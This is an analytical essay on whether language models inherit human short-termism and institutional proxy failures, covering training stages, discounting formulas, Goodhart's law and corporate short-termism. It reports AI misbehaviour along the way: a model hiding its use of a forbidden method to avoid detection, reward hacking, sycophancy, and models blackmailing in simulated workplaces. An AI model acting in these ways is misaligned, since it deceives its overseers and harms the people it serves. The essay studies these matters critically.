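# Whether AI systems trained on human data inherit and amplify human shortsightedness and institutional failures

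## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Their developers then adjust them using human ratings and automatic scores on set tasks. People are often impatient, and the firms and governments they build often put this quarter or this election ahead of the next decade. Some writers have asked whether AI systems pick up the same faults and make them worse. These faults are usually called short-termism, which means giving later consequences less weight than the person or institution would endorse on reflection. By this definition, someone who takes money today because the rent is due, and who would do the same after thinking it over, is impatient but not short-termist.

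### The claim in its three forms

Writers tend to state the claim as one thought, but it has three parts, and any of them could be true without the others.

The simplest version of the claim is that a system which learns from what people say and do copies their flaws along with their skills. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a mirror because it had learned from a vast record of human speech, and wrote that "the biases that we see there are our own." He counted long-term thinking among the things in short supply and traced many of the world's problems to a gap between the values people state and the intent their choices express. A revealed preference is what a person's choices or ratings suggest they want, while a considered preference is what they would want after reflection and with knowledge of the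 consequences. On O'Reilly's account, a model's training data contains plenty of evidence of both, and they conflict.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that a model that completes text has to predict how a person would continue it. People have goals, and some of them lie or grab power. A prompt tends to make the model imitate one of the many types of people in its training text, and nothing guarantees that this type is benevolent. A good predictor will therefore sometimes reproduce bad goals, including goals that aren't in the prompt. The paper lists malice, deception and self-preservation among the worrying human traits. It doesn't list impatience, but the same reasoning would apply to impatience if the text shows it often enough.

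The institutional form of the claim is that a system built to optimize a measure fails in the way that institutions fail, whether or not it copies humans. O'Reilly borrows from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross the idea that corporations are "slow AIs", to which people have given one overriding command, to increase profits and shareholder value. He blames that command for the conduct of fossil fuel companies that deny climate change and drug companies that peddle opioids. Executives and boards are supposed to restrain the corporation, but they are paid in stock options, so they share its reward. *Superintelligent Agents* makes the comparison more exactly. A firm's reward is profit, and the law is meant to mark out acceptable ways of earning it, but a firm with enough lawyers finds the gaps. AI researchers call the equivalent behaviour in a model reward hacking. In both cases somebody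 has set up a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they want, and by Goodhart's law a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once something optimizes it.

O'Reilly also writes that AIs "are created, owned, and managed by corporations, and will inherit their objectives." Here the inheritance comes from ownership. A firm could direct a perfectly wise adviser to maximize next quarter's earnings, and the result would be shortsighted through no fault of the adviser. In the narrower sense that matters for training, a model inherits a flaw when it has that flaw because of the human source it learned from.

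The remaining part of the claim is scale. *Wetware's Default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (the discussion site of a movement concerned with doing the most good), argues that people discount distant risks because their brains evolved to save effort and because their lives and careers are finite. This individual bias then becomes part of institutions, in the form of quarterly earnings reports and election cycles. In the essay's account, AI speeds up the process by making convincing falsehoods cheap to produce while fact-checking organisations run short of money, and by drawing enormous investment toward capability.

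The essay's figures are weaker than its rhetoric. It compares $109.1 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with $276 million from the National Institutes of Health for the ethics of AI in medicine, a ratio of nearly 400 to one. But the smaller figure is one agency's budget for one field, so the ratio is weak evidence about safety spending in general. The essay acknowledges, among other limits, that it oversimplifies a complicated causal history and that talk of "systems" can hide the particular people who made the decisions. It describes shortsighted people using a powerful tool, so it could be right even if AI models inherited none of that shortsightedness.

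It also includes exceptions. The Dutch water boards, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals are all examples of long-term thinking. They had conditions that, according to the essay, AI lacks: measurable threats, compatible incentives and a manageable pace. People wrote about those successes too, so a model trained on the human record has also been trained on accounts of them.

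### Two rival views

That last thought is close to the first rival view, that what AI takes from human text is mostly an asset. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that text is full of judgments about what is fair, rude, reasonable or harmful, and that a model can't predict the next word well without representing those judgments somehow. The essay calls the result a normative prior, meaning a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Later training selects within this prior, so it doesn't have to instill values from scratch.

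The essay accepts much of the claim it opposes, saying that models "inherit all of us." It discusses Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic described in April 2026. In rare tests, the model reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay interprets this as the kind of corner-cutting that overworked and under-supervised employees do under pressure, and recommends remedies that work on employees: clearer instructions, better review, and rewards for admitting partial failure. Cosmos Institute and O'Reilly therefore agree that models copy human traits, but disagree about whether the good or the bad predominates in what they copy.

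To its credit, the essay names observations that would refute it. One is that base models, which are trained only to predict text, show no tendency toward human behaviour that varies with the framing of the prompt. Another is that developers can align a system never exposed to human language, demonstrations or rewards as easily as they align a language model. Either result would show that human text contributes little. But these tests don't bear on the word "mostly", which would need some tally of inherited virtues against inherited vices that the essay does not attempt.

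The other rival view is that AI's failures will be unlike ours. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors cluster. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that language models' errors are scattered across subjects, and that the models are as confident when wrong as when right. Society's ways of catching mistakes, such as counting the instruments after surgery, are therefore poorly suited to AI errors. They note exceptions. Models are sensitive to the wording of a question, as people answering opinion polls are, and they lean toward familiar place names, which resembles the human habit of judging by whatever comes to mind first. Their examples come from models that have long since been replaced, so the details may be out of date,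 but the question of whether AI errors follow a human pattern still applies to newer models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a much stronger version of the claim. According to the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, learning from human data does give an AI a better chance of caring about the things people care about, but "this doesn't help much." The website's analogy is that monkeys at typewriters are astronomically likelier to produce one act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will still never produce it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, went through the book's argument premise by premise in a December 2025 talk. One premise is that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that merely happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with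 a comparison to natural selection. Carlsmith replies that the comparison fails because animals never had the concept of genetic fitness available to motivate them, whereas a model that has read human text does have concepts of goodness and badness. He still finds the premise plausible, because models are built so differently from people and sometimes reason in very odd ways.

If the drives are strange, a model's attitude to the future is an accident of its training. It could be more patient than any human or less, and studying human impatience would not help predict which. But the two rival views and the original claim can each be true of different flaws. One model could flatter people as a courtier does and also fail at arithmetic in a way no accountant ever has, so the question of inheritance has to be asked separately for each flaw.

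### How developers train a model, and where a flaw could enter

Developers make a language model in stages, and each offers a flaw a different way in.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text, one word or piece of a word at a time. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, gives the example of a model that has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to write more of it. The model learns the style without anyone programming in its rules, and it could learn a habit of putting things off the same way if the text showed that habit often enough. This way of inheriting human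 habits, the text route, carries whatever people wrote down, including behavior they described in order to condemn it.

After pretraining, developers train the model on human feedback. People rate the model's answers or say which of two they prefer. Since they cannot read every answer the model will ever give, developers commonly train a second network to predict the ratings, then adjust the model toward answers that this network scores highly. Flaws in the raters' judgment could enter at this stage. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. If raters reward immediate relief over later benefit, the model could learn to favor the short term, even if its pretraining text had been consistently prudent.

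Training on task rewards replaces the human rater with a program. The program checks whether the code passes its tests or the sum is correct, and training adjusts the model's weights toward whatever scored well. People still choose what the program scores and, by omission, what it ignores. A flaw introduced by the chosen objective need not come from human data. A program that learned a game solely by playing against itself would exploit a badly designed score just as readily. Such a flaw may look exactly like a company's failing without being inherited from anyone. The institutional form of the claim is mostly about this route, while the mirror metaphor is mostly about the training text.

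According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data in initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from what developers do afterwards and from extra computation when the model is used. This shift gives the raters and the objectives more influence than they had when O'Reilly was writing about GPT-4, though later training does not necessarily erase what the model learned from the text.

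### Three things called shortsightedness

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to replace its old water pipes this year, and the system recommends waiting. The pipes burst eight years later. People would call the advice shortsighted, but three different defects could have produced it.

The system may have foreseen the burst but given it little weight because it was eight years away. That would be a steep discount rate, which is how fast the value of a reward, or the badness of a loss, falls the further away it is in time. Or the system may have cared about the eighth year as much as the first but failed to work out what happens to old pipes, which would be poor planning, a lack of competence. Or its training may have rewarded budgets that balanced within the year, so the training signal stopped before a burst pipe could affect a score.

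Economists and psychologists have exact ways of describing the discount rate. Let A be the amount of a reward, D the delay before it arrives and V its value now. Exponential discounting gives

V = A·d^D

where d is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of value that survives each day of waiting. Hyperbolic discounting gives

V = A/(1 + kD)

where a larger k means more impatience. The exponential curve loses the same proportion of its value every day. The hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens: its rate of loss at delay D is k/(1 + kD), so with k = 0.05 it loses value at 5% a day to begin with and at only 1.25% a day once the delay has reached 60 days.

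This flattening makes preferences reverse. Someone with k = 0.05 who can have $50 today or $60 in ten days values the $60 at 60/(1 + 0.5) = $40 now, so they take the $50. If both payments are delayed long enough, still ten days apart, the same person prefers the $60.

| Days until the $50 | Value now of the $50 | Value now of the $60, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| 30 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
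| 60 | $12.50 | $13.33 |

From 60 days away, they prefer to wait for the $60. At 30 days they value the two options equally, and after that they prefer the $50, even though the payments haven't changed.

An exponential discounter never does this, because delaying both payments equally multiplies their values by the same factor, and whichever was worth more still is. The exponential formula also doesn't describe ordinary impatience very well. To prefer $50 today to $60 in ten days, an exponential discounter must have a d below about 0.982, and at that rate $100 a year from now is worth less than 13 cents. The hyperbolic chooser in the table values it at a little over $5, which is still very impatient but less absurd.

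The reversal also connects the formula to short-termism. A person who plans to wait and then takes the $50 has overruled their own earlier judgment, and if they would stand by that earlier judgment, the later choice is short-termist in the strict sense. Someone who discounts at a steep but constant exponential rate does not reverse their plans this way, so calling their choices a mistake requires some other reason. Researchers now fit the same curves to language models' choices, which lets them test whether a model is impatient and whether its discount curve has the same shape as people's.

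Poor planning needs a different test from impatience. Choosing between $50 sooner and $60 later involves no planning, so a model can choose patiently and still fail to plan a month-long project. *Superintelligent Agents* reported in early 2025 that Claude matched good programmers on software tasks of a few hours, but that people did better on longer ones. Such limits change quickly. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, wrote in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A defect that shrinks as models become more capable is unlikely to be a human fault that they absorbed. Better planning may also increase risk. *Superintelligent Agents* describes AI with bad goals and long horizons as the greatest danger, and by that reasoning a shortsighted system would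 be safer.

A signal that stops early leaves out later consequences entirely, rather than discounting them. In the notation above, V equals A up to some cut-off and zero beyond it, however large A is. When a rater scores an answer on reading it, the cut-off is the end of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, engineers often add a discount by multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. They often choose the factor for mathematical convenience, and it need not reflect how patient anyone is.

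### What would show inheritance, and what would show amplification

A model that takes the $50 may have a flaw, but its choice doesn't show where the flaw came from. The cause could be the text, the raters or the reward. The model may also be repeating a pattern from the many psychology papers in its training data in which people take the $50. Even if its answers formed a perfect hyperbola, that explanation would still be possible.

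We have evidence that a model inherits a flaw from human data if changing the data, with everything else held fixed, changes the flaw. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on a different trait, the tendency to misbehave. It pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then had them choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of scenarios. The models chose the misbehaving action 45% of the time with ordinary text, 31% with most discussion of AI filtered out, 51% with added invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and 9% with added documents about AIs behaving well. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples still chose the misbehaving action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model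 trained on ordinary text.

Adding bad examples gave less consistent results. The rise to 51% did not carry over to scenarios that the added documents had not covered, and after further training the model with the bad examples misbehaved less than the ordinary one, so more bad text does not always produce a worse model. The experiment also concerns text about machines, which a filter can find by its vocabulary, and this filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. Human impatience has no distinctive vocabulary and is spread through novels, business news and advice columns. Filtering it out would remove much of the written record, so adding text is a more practical test.

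*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how little added text may be needed to change a model's behavior. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which had a helpful character who begins giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model given only benign stories. It never did so with polite users. In another experiment, on the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6, a character's body language implied an unspoken dislike of spreadsheets, and the model became less inclined to choose spreadsheet tasks. Impatience in real text is often unspoken too, so the spreadsheet result is more relevant here. However, both experiments used a concentrated set of purpose-written stories after pretraining, which is very different from training on ordinary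 internet text. They show that a model can pick up a preference from text, but leave open whether models have picked up human impatience this way.

A flaw is amplified when it is larger in the model, or in its effects, than in the human source, so showing amplification requires measuring the people as well as the model. If the people behind a model's training discount at k = 0.05 and the model does too, the model has at most inherited their impatience. If the model discounts at k = 0.10, so that $60 in ten days is worth $30 to it instead of $40, the flaw has grown. The result depends on which people are measured. *Story Imprinting* found that the assistant takes on traits more readily from characters who resemble it, helpful ones more than dismissive ones, and those linked to elite universities more than others. A model that looks more or less patient than the general public may therefore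 be a faithful copy of some narrower group.

Amplification in effects is harder to measure, because it can occur even when the model is no worse than the human data it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. When people rely on their own judgment, some are too cautious and others too hasty, and some of these mistakes cancel out. If many of them consult the same few models, a slight bias toward the near term would consistently push their decisions in the same direction. Detecting this would require comparing what people decide with and without the models, over a period long enough for the later consequences to appear.

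## The comparison between AI systems and human institutions

The argument from institutions is that AI systems will fail in the way that institutions do, because both are directed at proxies. Institutions pursue proxies because they can't observe what they want. A school system that wants educated children can see only their test scores, and a company that wants lasting value sees its quarterly earnings. Most proxies capture this year's results better than the next decade's, so institutions that pursue them become shortsighted. Proxies also omit costs that fall on outsiders, so institutions neglect those too. Developers train AI systems on proxies as well, which is why the argument predicts the same failures in them.

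Hardly anyone disputes that institutions use proxies. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, points out that competition makes them unavoidable, because a contest needs a measure to score competitors by. Profit stands in for value to consumers, patient numbers for a hospital's performance, and a journal's citation rate for the value of its science. The later steps of the argument are less secure, because proxies may do less harm to institutions than it assumes, and training a model may differ from running a firm in ways that matter.

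### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart's law" more broadly, for any case in which optimization breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy, and sorts these cases by how the link breaks.

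In the regressional variant, the proxy is noisy. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal, so a high M reflects some real quality and some luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. If G and the noise both follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate who scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average. A higher score still predicts a better candidate, and anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. A critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect.

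The extremal variant is harder to anticipate. It occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings could predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane.

The causal variant arises when someone improves a measure without advancing the goal behind it, as when a teacher raises every pupil's grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a network that predicts human ratings might learn to reward length. A model trained to score well with that network would then write longer answers that were no better.

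The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own goals. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warns that later ones might. In rare cases during testing, Claude Mythos hid its use of a forbidden method, which suggests the warning was justified.

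In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the harm from over-optimizing a measure depends on the measure's errors, and especially on how often they are enormous. Suppose that every option has a true value between 0 and 10, and that the score equals the true value except for one option in a thousand, where some quirk adds 100 points. Someone who compares ten options will probably not encounter the quirk and will choose the best of the ten. Someone who compares ten thousand will find about ten options with the quirk and choose among those, so comparing a thousand times as many options gives roughly the same result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless. Under the strong version it does harm, as it would here if the quirk also caused damage.

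The best reason to expect AI to amplify an institution's failings without adding new ones is the number of plans it could compare. A committee compares a handful, while an AI system could compare millions. If the measure used to compare plans has rare, large errors, the AI system will find errors that the committee would probably miss.

### What holds proxy failure back

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a reward for each dead rat, and later for each rat's tail. Soon people noticed rats without tails in the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the reward. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

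John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, treat this as a case of what they call proxy failure, and argue that it is a risk in any system with a goal. In their account, a regulator with a goal (the officials) rewards or selects agents (the residents) using a proxy for that goal (the tails). Proxy failure can happen without anyone cheating. Addictive drugs, for example, interfere with dopamine, which the brain uses as a rough signal of value, and the neural connections that lead to drug use grow stronger although no part of the brain intends it. John and colleagues list AI objectives in the same table as corporate profits, exam results and animal courtship signals.

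Regulators rely on proxies because they can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence, and still have to rank their options. Pressure toward failure arises when rewards depend on the proxy and the system is complicated enough that agents can raise the proxy without serving the goal. John and colleagues suspect that more complicated systems are more prone to failure, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

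AI training meets both conditions. But pressure toward failure doesn't guarantee failure, and much of their article is about what restrains it. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and the typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. Economists who model such schemes find that the less exactly a measure captures the goal, the weaker the reward for it should be, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed salaries.

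Firms also face a harder constraint, because a company whose internal targets drift too far from what customers will buy loses money and may go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with the apocryphal story of a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded it for the number produced, then one immense nail when they switched to weight.

Whether markets restrain AI developers in the same way depends on what customers notice. Users will abandon a model that gives wrong directions, because they find out within the hour. They are much less likely to abandon one whose advice goes wrong eight years later or harms somebody else. Market discipline is therefore weakest against the flaws that the argument from institutions is about.

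### Three years, scored on the first

A measure can produce shortsighted choices by itself. Suppose a company, or an AI system advising it, must choose between two plans. Plan A pays 10 in the first year and nothing in the next two. Plan B pays 4 in the first year and 8 in each of the next two. B pays twice as much in total, but if the score covers only the first year, A wins by 10 to 4.

Making the chooser more patient doesn't help. Let d be the fraction of value that survives a year's wait. To someone who looks at all three years, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 + 8d + 8d². The two are equal when d is 0.5, so anyone who discounts by less than half per year prefers B. But the first-year score doesn't depend on d, because the first year's payment involves no waiting, so even a perfectly patient chooser who wants the highest score picks A.

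| Chooser | Score covers year one | Score covers all three years |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly patient (d = 1) | Plan A, 10 to 4 | Plan B, 20 to 10 |
| Very impatient (d = 0.2) | Plan A, 10 to 4 | Plan A, 10 to 5.92 |

A patient chooser and an impatient one look identical when they are scored only on the first year. When the score covers a longer period, the patient one switches to B and the impatient one doesn't. Researchers can run the same test on a trained system to find out whether its shortsightedness came from the score.

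A better search makes the result worse if it finds a third plan that gains 12 in the first year and loses 10 in each of the next two, for a total loss of 8. This plan beats the other two on the first-year score. The score also leaves out harm to outsiders. If plan A did 15 worth of damage to the neighbours in its first year, it would still score 10.

The example assumes that the score contains no information about the future, which isn't true of every proxy. A company's current share price, for instance, includes investors' forecasts of later years. If investors understood both plans and were reasonably patient, a company that wanted a high share price would choose B. So the claim that proxies make firms shortsighted depends on how well investors forecast and whether managers trust them to forecast well.

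### The dispute over corporate short-termism

In a well-known survey, *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) questioned financial executives at 401 firms, most of them chief financial officers. If their company was likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9% said they would alter accounting assumptions. More generally, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth.

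These answers look like plan A, since managers would cut spending that pays off later to reach this quarter's number. The survey suggests they would do this partly because they believed investors, who expect a well-run firm to be able to find the money, react severely to a missed target. One executive told the interviewers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," and more than three-quarters said that concern for a manager's outside reputation helps explain the wish to hit the benchmark.

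Most of the executives thought they were making an appropriate choice because they considered market turmoil the greater evil. Graham and colleagues accept that this may be the best available decision, given how investors behave. Because the executives endorsed their own decisions, they were not short-termist in the strict sense. If there is shortsightedness, it lies in the arrangement between managers and investors, so replacing the managers with more patient people might change little.

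The survey has weaknesses that Graham and colleagues discuss themselves. Only about a tenth of the executives they approached responded, and people don't always do what they say they would. The survey also followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when admitting to cutting research may have felt safer than admitting to creative accounting. But executives have little reason to invent discreditable answers, so the true figures could be higher. A larger problem is that the survey counts the managers who would sacrifice value but doesn't measure how much. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal later claimed in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the recent high-profile frauds did. But that loss could exceed the cost of a few scandals and still be small relative to the value of all listed companies.

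Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, looks at the economy as a whole and argues that the problem is overstated. He finds that American corporate research spending has held up and that investors have placed enormous values on technology companies that earned little for years. If stock-market pressure were making companies neglect the long term, he would expect the opposite. Cash that one firm returns to its shareholders can also pay for another firm's long-term project.

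Roe and the survey can both be right, because thousands of managers might trim maintenance every March while the economy keeps funding research elsewhere. If so, the argument that proxies make institutions shortsighted holds only in a weak form. Quarterly targets push managers toward the near term, but other parts of the system counteract this, perhaps enough to cancel most of the effect.

The evidence that firms neglect costs to outsiders is stronger. Economists call these costs negative externalities, and John and colleagues give environmental degradation and the risk of catastrophic climate change as examples. A company that ruins its own future eventually goes bankrupt, but ruining somebody else's doesn't bankrupt it, and the money it saves may even help it outcompete its rivals. A carbon tax would add the missing cost to the price. Like scoring results over three years instead of one,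 the tax would change the measure being optimized and leave the optimizer unchanged.

### Whether training a model fits the pattern

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two gaps in training a model, although one is enough for the argument. Developers can't write down what they want as a formula, so they train on something simpler, such as ratings, which people usually give before the consequences of the advice appear. Another example is a program that predicted patients' medical costs instead of their medical needs.

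The second gap is between the formula and the trained model. Maier and colleagues divide it into three errors that add together. A finite network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the training process stops short of the best solution available. None of the errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. A vision model may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, then fail when an insect appears against a different background.

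Maier and colleagues conclude from these gaps that strong optimization plausibly leads by default to the harmful form of Goodhart's law, and that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose systems because they can't locate the breaking point in advance. This is a more cautious version of the employer's reason for paying a plain salary. The weak step in the argument is the one from strong optimization to harm. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the outcome depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong, and the theorem doesn't determine how often that happens for a particular model. Maier and colleagues answer that a favourable pattern of errors would be a lucky exception. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it doesn't establish that today's models are past the breaking point.

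The comparison with institutions is also weaker if training doesn't produce a system that purely pursues its score. A model trained on first-year results might instead learn to recommend what a sensible adviser would, because its training text contains a great deal of sensible advice and such advice often scores well. An error in the proxy would then tilt its recommendations only partly toward the near term. The model can also make strange errors of its own, such as mistaking leaves for insects, which the history of companies doesn't help predict.

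The problem of harm to outsiders carries over to AI more directly. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that formalises the old intuition that leaving some of our preferences out of a system's goal can be catastrophic when the system uses its resources optimally. With a fixed budget, money spent on something the goal omits can't be spent on something it includes. A perfect optimizer therefore spends nothing on the omitted things, while a mediocre one still spends some through inefficiency.

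### Corporations as slow AIs

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that Silicon Valley's fear of a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences describes Silicon Valley itself. In his view, such a machine would lack insight, the ability to notice that one's own goal is foolish, and corporations already lack it. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Charles Stross, whose phrase "slow AIs" O'Reilly borrowed, used the same resemblance to argue that people can learn how goal-driven artificial systems behave from the history of corporations, which they have lived alongside for centuries.

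The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in an essay titled "Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers." People who worry about AI are worried about actual machines, because of how programs pursue the goals they are given. Showing that the worry also applies to capitalism doesn't answer their reasons for it. If anything, a second example of the same failure should make the first more believable.

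Alexander is right that Chiang's diagnosis doesn't reduce the danger, since a fear can be a projection and still be correct. But the resemblance between AI systems and corporations isn't strong evidence for the danger either, because an analogy supports a conclusion only if the two things share whatever caused the result. Goodhart's law is a good candidate for a shared cause, because it follows from selecting on an imperfect measure, whatever does the selecting. Career concerns are a poor candidate. The executives in Graham and colleagues' survey sacrificed value largely to protect their reputations, and a training process has no reputation. To the extent that corporate short-termism comes from managers' fear of dismissal, a model could acquire it only from the text those managers and their critics wrote, and the comparison with corporations isn't evidence that it has.

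A corporation consists of people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, while a model that runs as thousands of identical copies lacks that variety. But a developer can train the same model twice with different objectives and compare the results, which nobody can do with a corporation. The analogy is therefore most useful as a source of experiments. If the measure used to score a system causes its shortsightedness, then extending the score to later years should make the system less shortsighted, whether or not it learned from human text.

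A flaw that came from the measure in this way would not count as inherited. The analogy also can't show whether AI systems fail worse than a human institution would, given the same task and the same score.

### An economy that builds AI

Instead of comparing AI to institutions, some recent writers argue that institutions affect AI directly, because it is built and used inside them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that because today's growth-oriented economy isn't aligned with human wellbeing or environmental sustainability, AI developed inside it is unlikely to be aligned with them either. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members want rich countries to stop treating growth in national income as a goal. In their view, developing very capable AI in an economy that pursues endless growth would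 amount to training the AI to pursue growth, possibly at the expense of humanity.

The claim that AI systems inherit an economy's faults is more plausible as a claim about companies' choices than about training itself, since developers train models on text, ratings and task scores, not national income. Competition and the need for profit influence which scores a company picks, how long it tests a model and what it sells the model to do. These choices could make an AI system shortsighted even if everyone who worked on it was patient. But an economy's faults don't pass automatically into everything it produces. Profit-seeking companies also make vaccines, and whether a product serves people depends on how closely profit tracks the benefit in its market. O'Neill and colleagues don't measure this for AI, so their paper gives a reason for suspicion without showing how much misalignment to expect.

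O'Neill and colleagues propose replacing optimizing with satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without maximizing any single objective. This works on the three-year example. If a plan must pay at least 3 in every year, B passes and A fails, however large A's first payment is. The plan that pays (12, −10, −10) also fails, so extra search no longer does damage. But somebody still has to estimate what each plan will pay in years two and three, which the first-year score left out. The thresholds are also proxies. O'Neill and colleagues would base theirs on the Doughnut, a framework of minimum social standards and maximum environmental pressures, and a government that rewarded people for meeting those indicators would give them a reason to game them. They also want to convert the leading AI companies into nonprofits with collective ownership. This would weaken the profit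 motive, but the story of the Soviet nails suggests that proxies can fail badly without one.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that models learn both cooperative and coercive behavior from text. They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways: sharing, hierarchy, balanced reciprocity and pricing. Text contains examples of all four, along with the coercive forms they take when one side holds most of the power. In their account, blackmail combines the force of hierarchy with the logic of pricing. Most of this text is cooperative, so models are usually helpful, and training on human feedback strengthens the tendency. But the coercive patterns remain and can surface when a test threatens a model and gives it leverage over somebody.

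Sornette and colleagues use this to explain why models in simulated workplaces have resorted to blackmail. The theory fits those results, but it would fit nearly any result, since the text contains both cooperation and coercion and the theory doesn't predict how often each will appear. Their view that developers can't remove such behaviour without badly distorting what a model knows about society also looks too strong. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced misbehaviour by adding documents about well-behaved AIs, although they tested a small model on written scenarios, and the change may not hold under the kind of pressure Sornette and colleagues have in mind.

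Sornette and colleagues' larger claim is that AI would leave societies less time to correct their mistakes. Human societies have always pursued contradictory goals, they argue, and have survived partly because consequences spread slowly and trouble in one area often stayed there. A bad policy could take decades to do its damage, which left time to notice. AI that matched people across most kinds of thinking would speed up decisions and connect different parts of society more closely, so the old contradictions would reach a crisis before institutions could adapt. This would amplify the effects of human shortsightedness even if the AI were no more shortsighted than its makers. Financial crises, arms races and environmental damage illustrate what they mean by short-term incentives outrunning governance, but these examples don't measure how much the delays helped.

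Delay gives people time to notice a bad policy, but it also gives those who profit from the policy time to defend it. O'Neill and colleagues, who also worry about speed, suggest that very capable AI might overcome the computational difficulty that has long been an argument against economic planning. If so, AI could speed up the correction of mistakes as well as the mistakes themselves. Which effect would be larger probably depends on who has access to the systems and what they ask for.

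In a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues focus on institutions' need for people. Firms have needed workers and customers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence has kept institutions somewhat responsive to human interests, even when their official measures of success were flawed, because people could strike, vote, emigrate or stop buying. As AI systems take over the work, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to what people want, and citizens lose the means of correcting them. This could happen without a sudden seizure of power, through steps that each look sensible to the firm or ministry taking them.

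Their argument makes human participation one of the restraints on proxy failure, so removing people could turn a tolerable proxy into a dangerous one. It also assumes that much of this restraint came from institutions' dependence on people. States that live on oil revenue offer an imperfect test, since they need less from their taxpayers. Many of them treat their citizens badly. But Norway, which also has oil, set up the sovereign wealth fund that *Wetware's Default* counts among the rare successes of long-term thinking, so a government can stay careful about the future after it comes to depend less on its people's taxes.

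## What can be inferred from the choices of shortsighted people

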